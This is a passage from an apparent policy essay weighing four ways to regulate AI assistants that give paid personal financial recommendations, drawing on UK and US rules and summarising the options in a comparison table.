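Lawmakers could regulate by function, so that any company whose assistant gives personal recommendations needs the same licence as a human adviser. This would most directly answer the complaint about unequal rules and give users full redress, but it could also lead assistants to refuse ordinary questions. Caspi and colleagues argue that models are so complex that it would be almost impossible to prove whether one complies. But a regulator can test the recommendations of ChatGPT or Gemini without understanding the model, as the auditors of these systems do. Caspi and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose tool leaves no clearly identifiable person or company to hold liable. This is a real difficulty for a model that someone downloads and runs on a laptop, but the companies responsible for ChatGPT and Gemini are easy to find.

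A narrower approach would use the UK's Designated Activities Regime, created in 2023. It lets the Treasury designate an activity and the FCA write rules for anyone who carries it on, without requiring a full licence. The Treasury might designate the paid recommendation of financial products by an automated assistant. The FCA could then require disclosure, ban payment for ranking, or require records. Mills lists the regime among the tools for graduated intervention and wants the FCA to have direct powers under it. However, designation needs regulations from the Treasury, and the FCA has said that it will not ask for legislative change. Rules limited to paid recommendations would also miss an assistant that favours famous names without being paid.

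A third possibility is an exemption that would let a company give personal recommendations without a licence if it took no money from the providers it recommended, told users which providers it had compared, kept records and joined an ombudsman scheme. *Lowe* already works a little like this, since a publisher is exempt only while it stays disinterested. The SEC can exclude people from the definition of an adviser by rule or order, so an American version might not need an act of Congress. The exemption would also encourage companies to refuse payments from providers, because refusing would be cheaper than getting a licence. But companies would have no reason to use it as long as the FCA tells them they don't need a licence.

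The last option is to rely on consumer law, which is roughly the present position. It applies to every company, and in the UK the CMA can now fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. That is enough to deal with a company that promises independence and sells its recommendations. But Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission report which found that how well consumer law works against AI harms depends on context, and that the law may need reform. Consumer law also has no suitability test, so a company whose assistant never asks about debt has probably not broken it.

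| Option | Can the assistant's maker keep the $60? | Compensation for the user | Risk of losing cheap guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate by function | Not in the UK; with disclosure in the US | Ombudsman in the UK, arbitration or the courts in the US | High |
| Designate paid recommendations | Depends on the rules; a ban is possible | Only if the rules provide it | Low |
| Exempt with conditions | No | Ombudsman, if that is a condition | Low |
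| Consumer law only | Yes, if it is open about the payment | The courts, or a regulator's order | Very low |

The two middle options fit the arithmetic above better than the others because they act on the payment and leave the guidance in place. Designation has the advantage that companies cannot opt out of it. Because the payment would trigger it, no one would first have to decide whether a chatbot gives advice.
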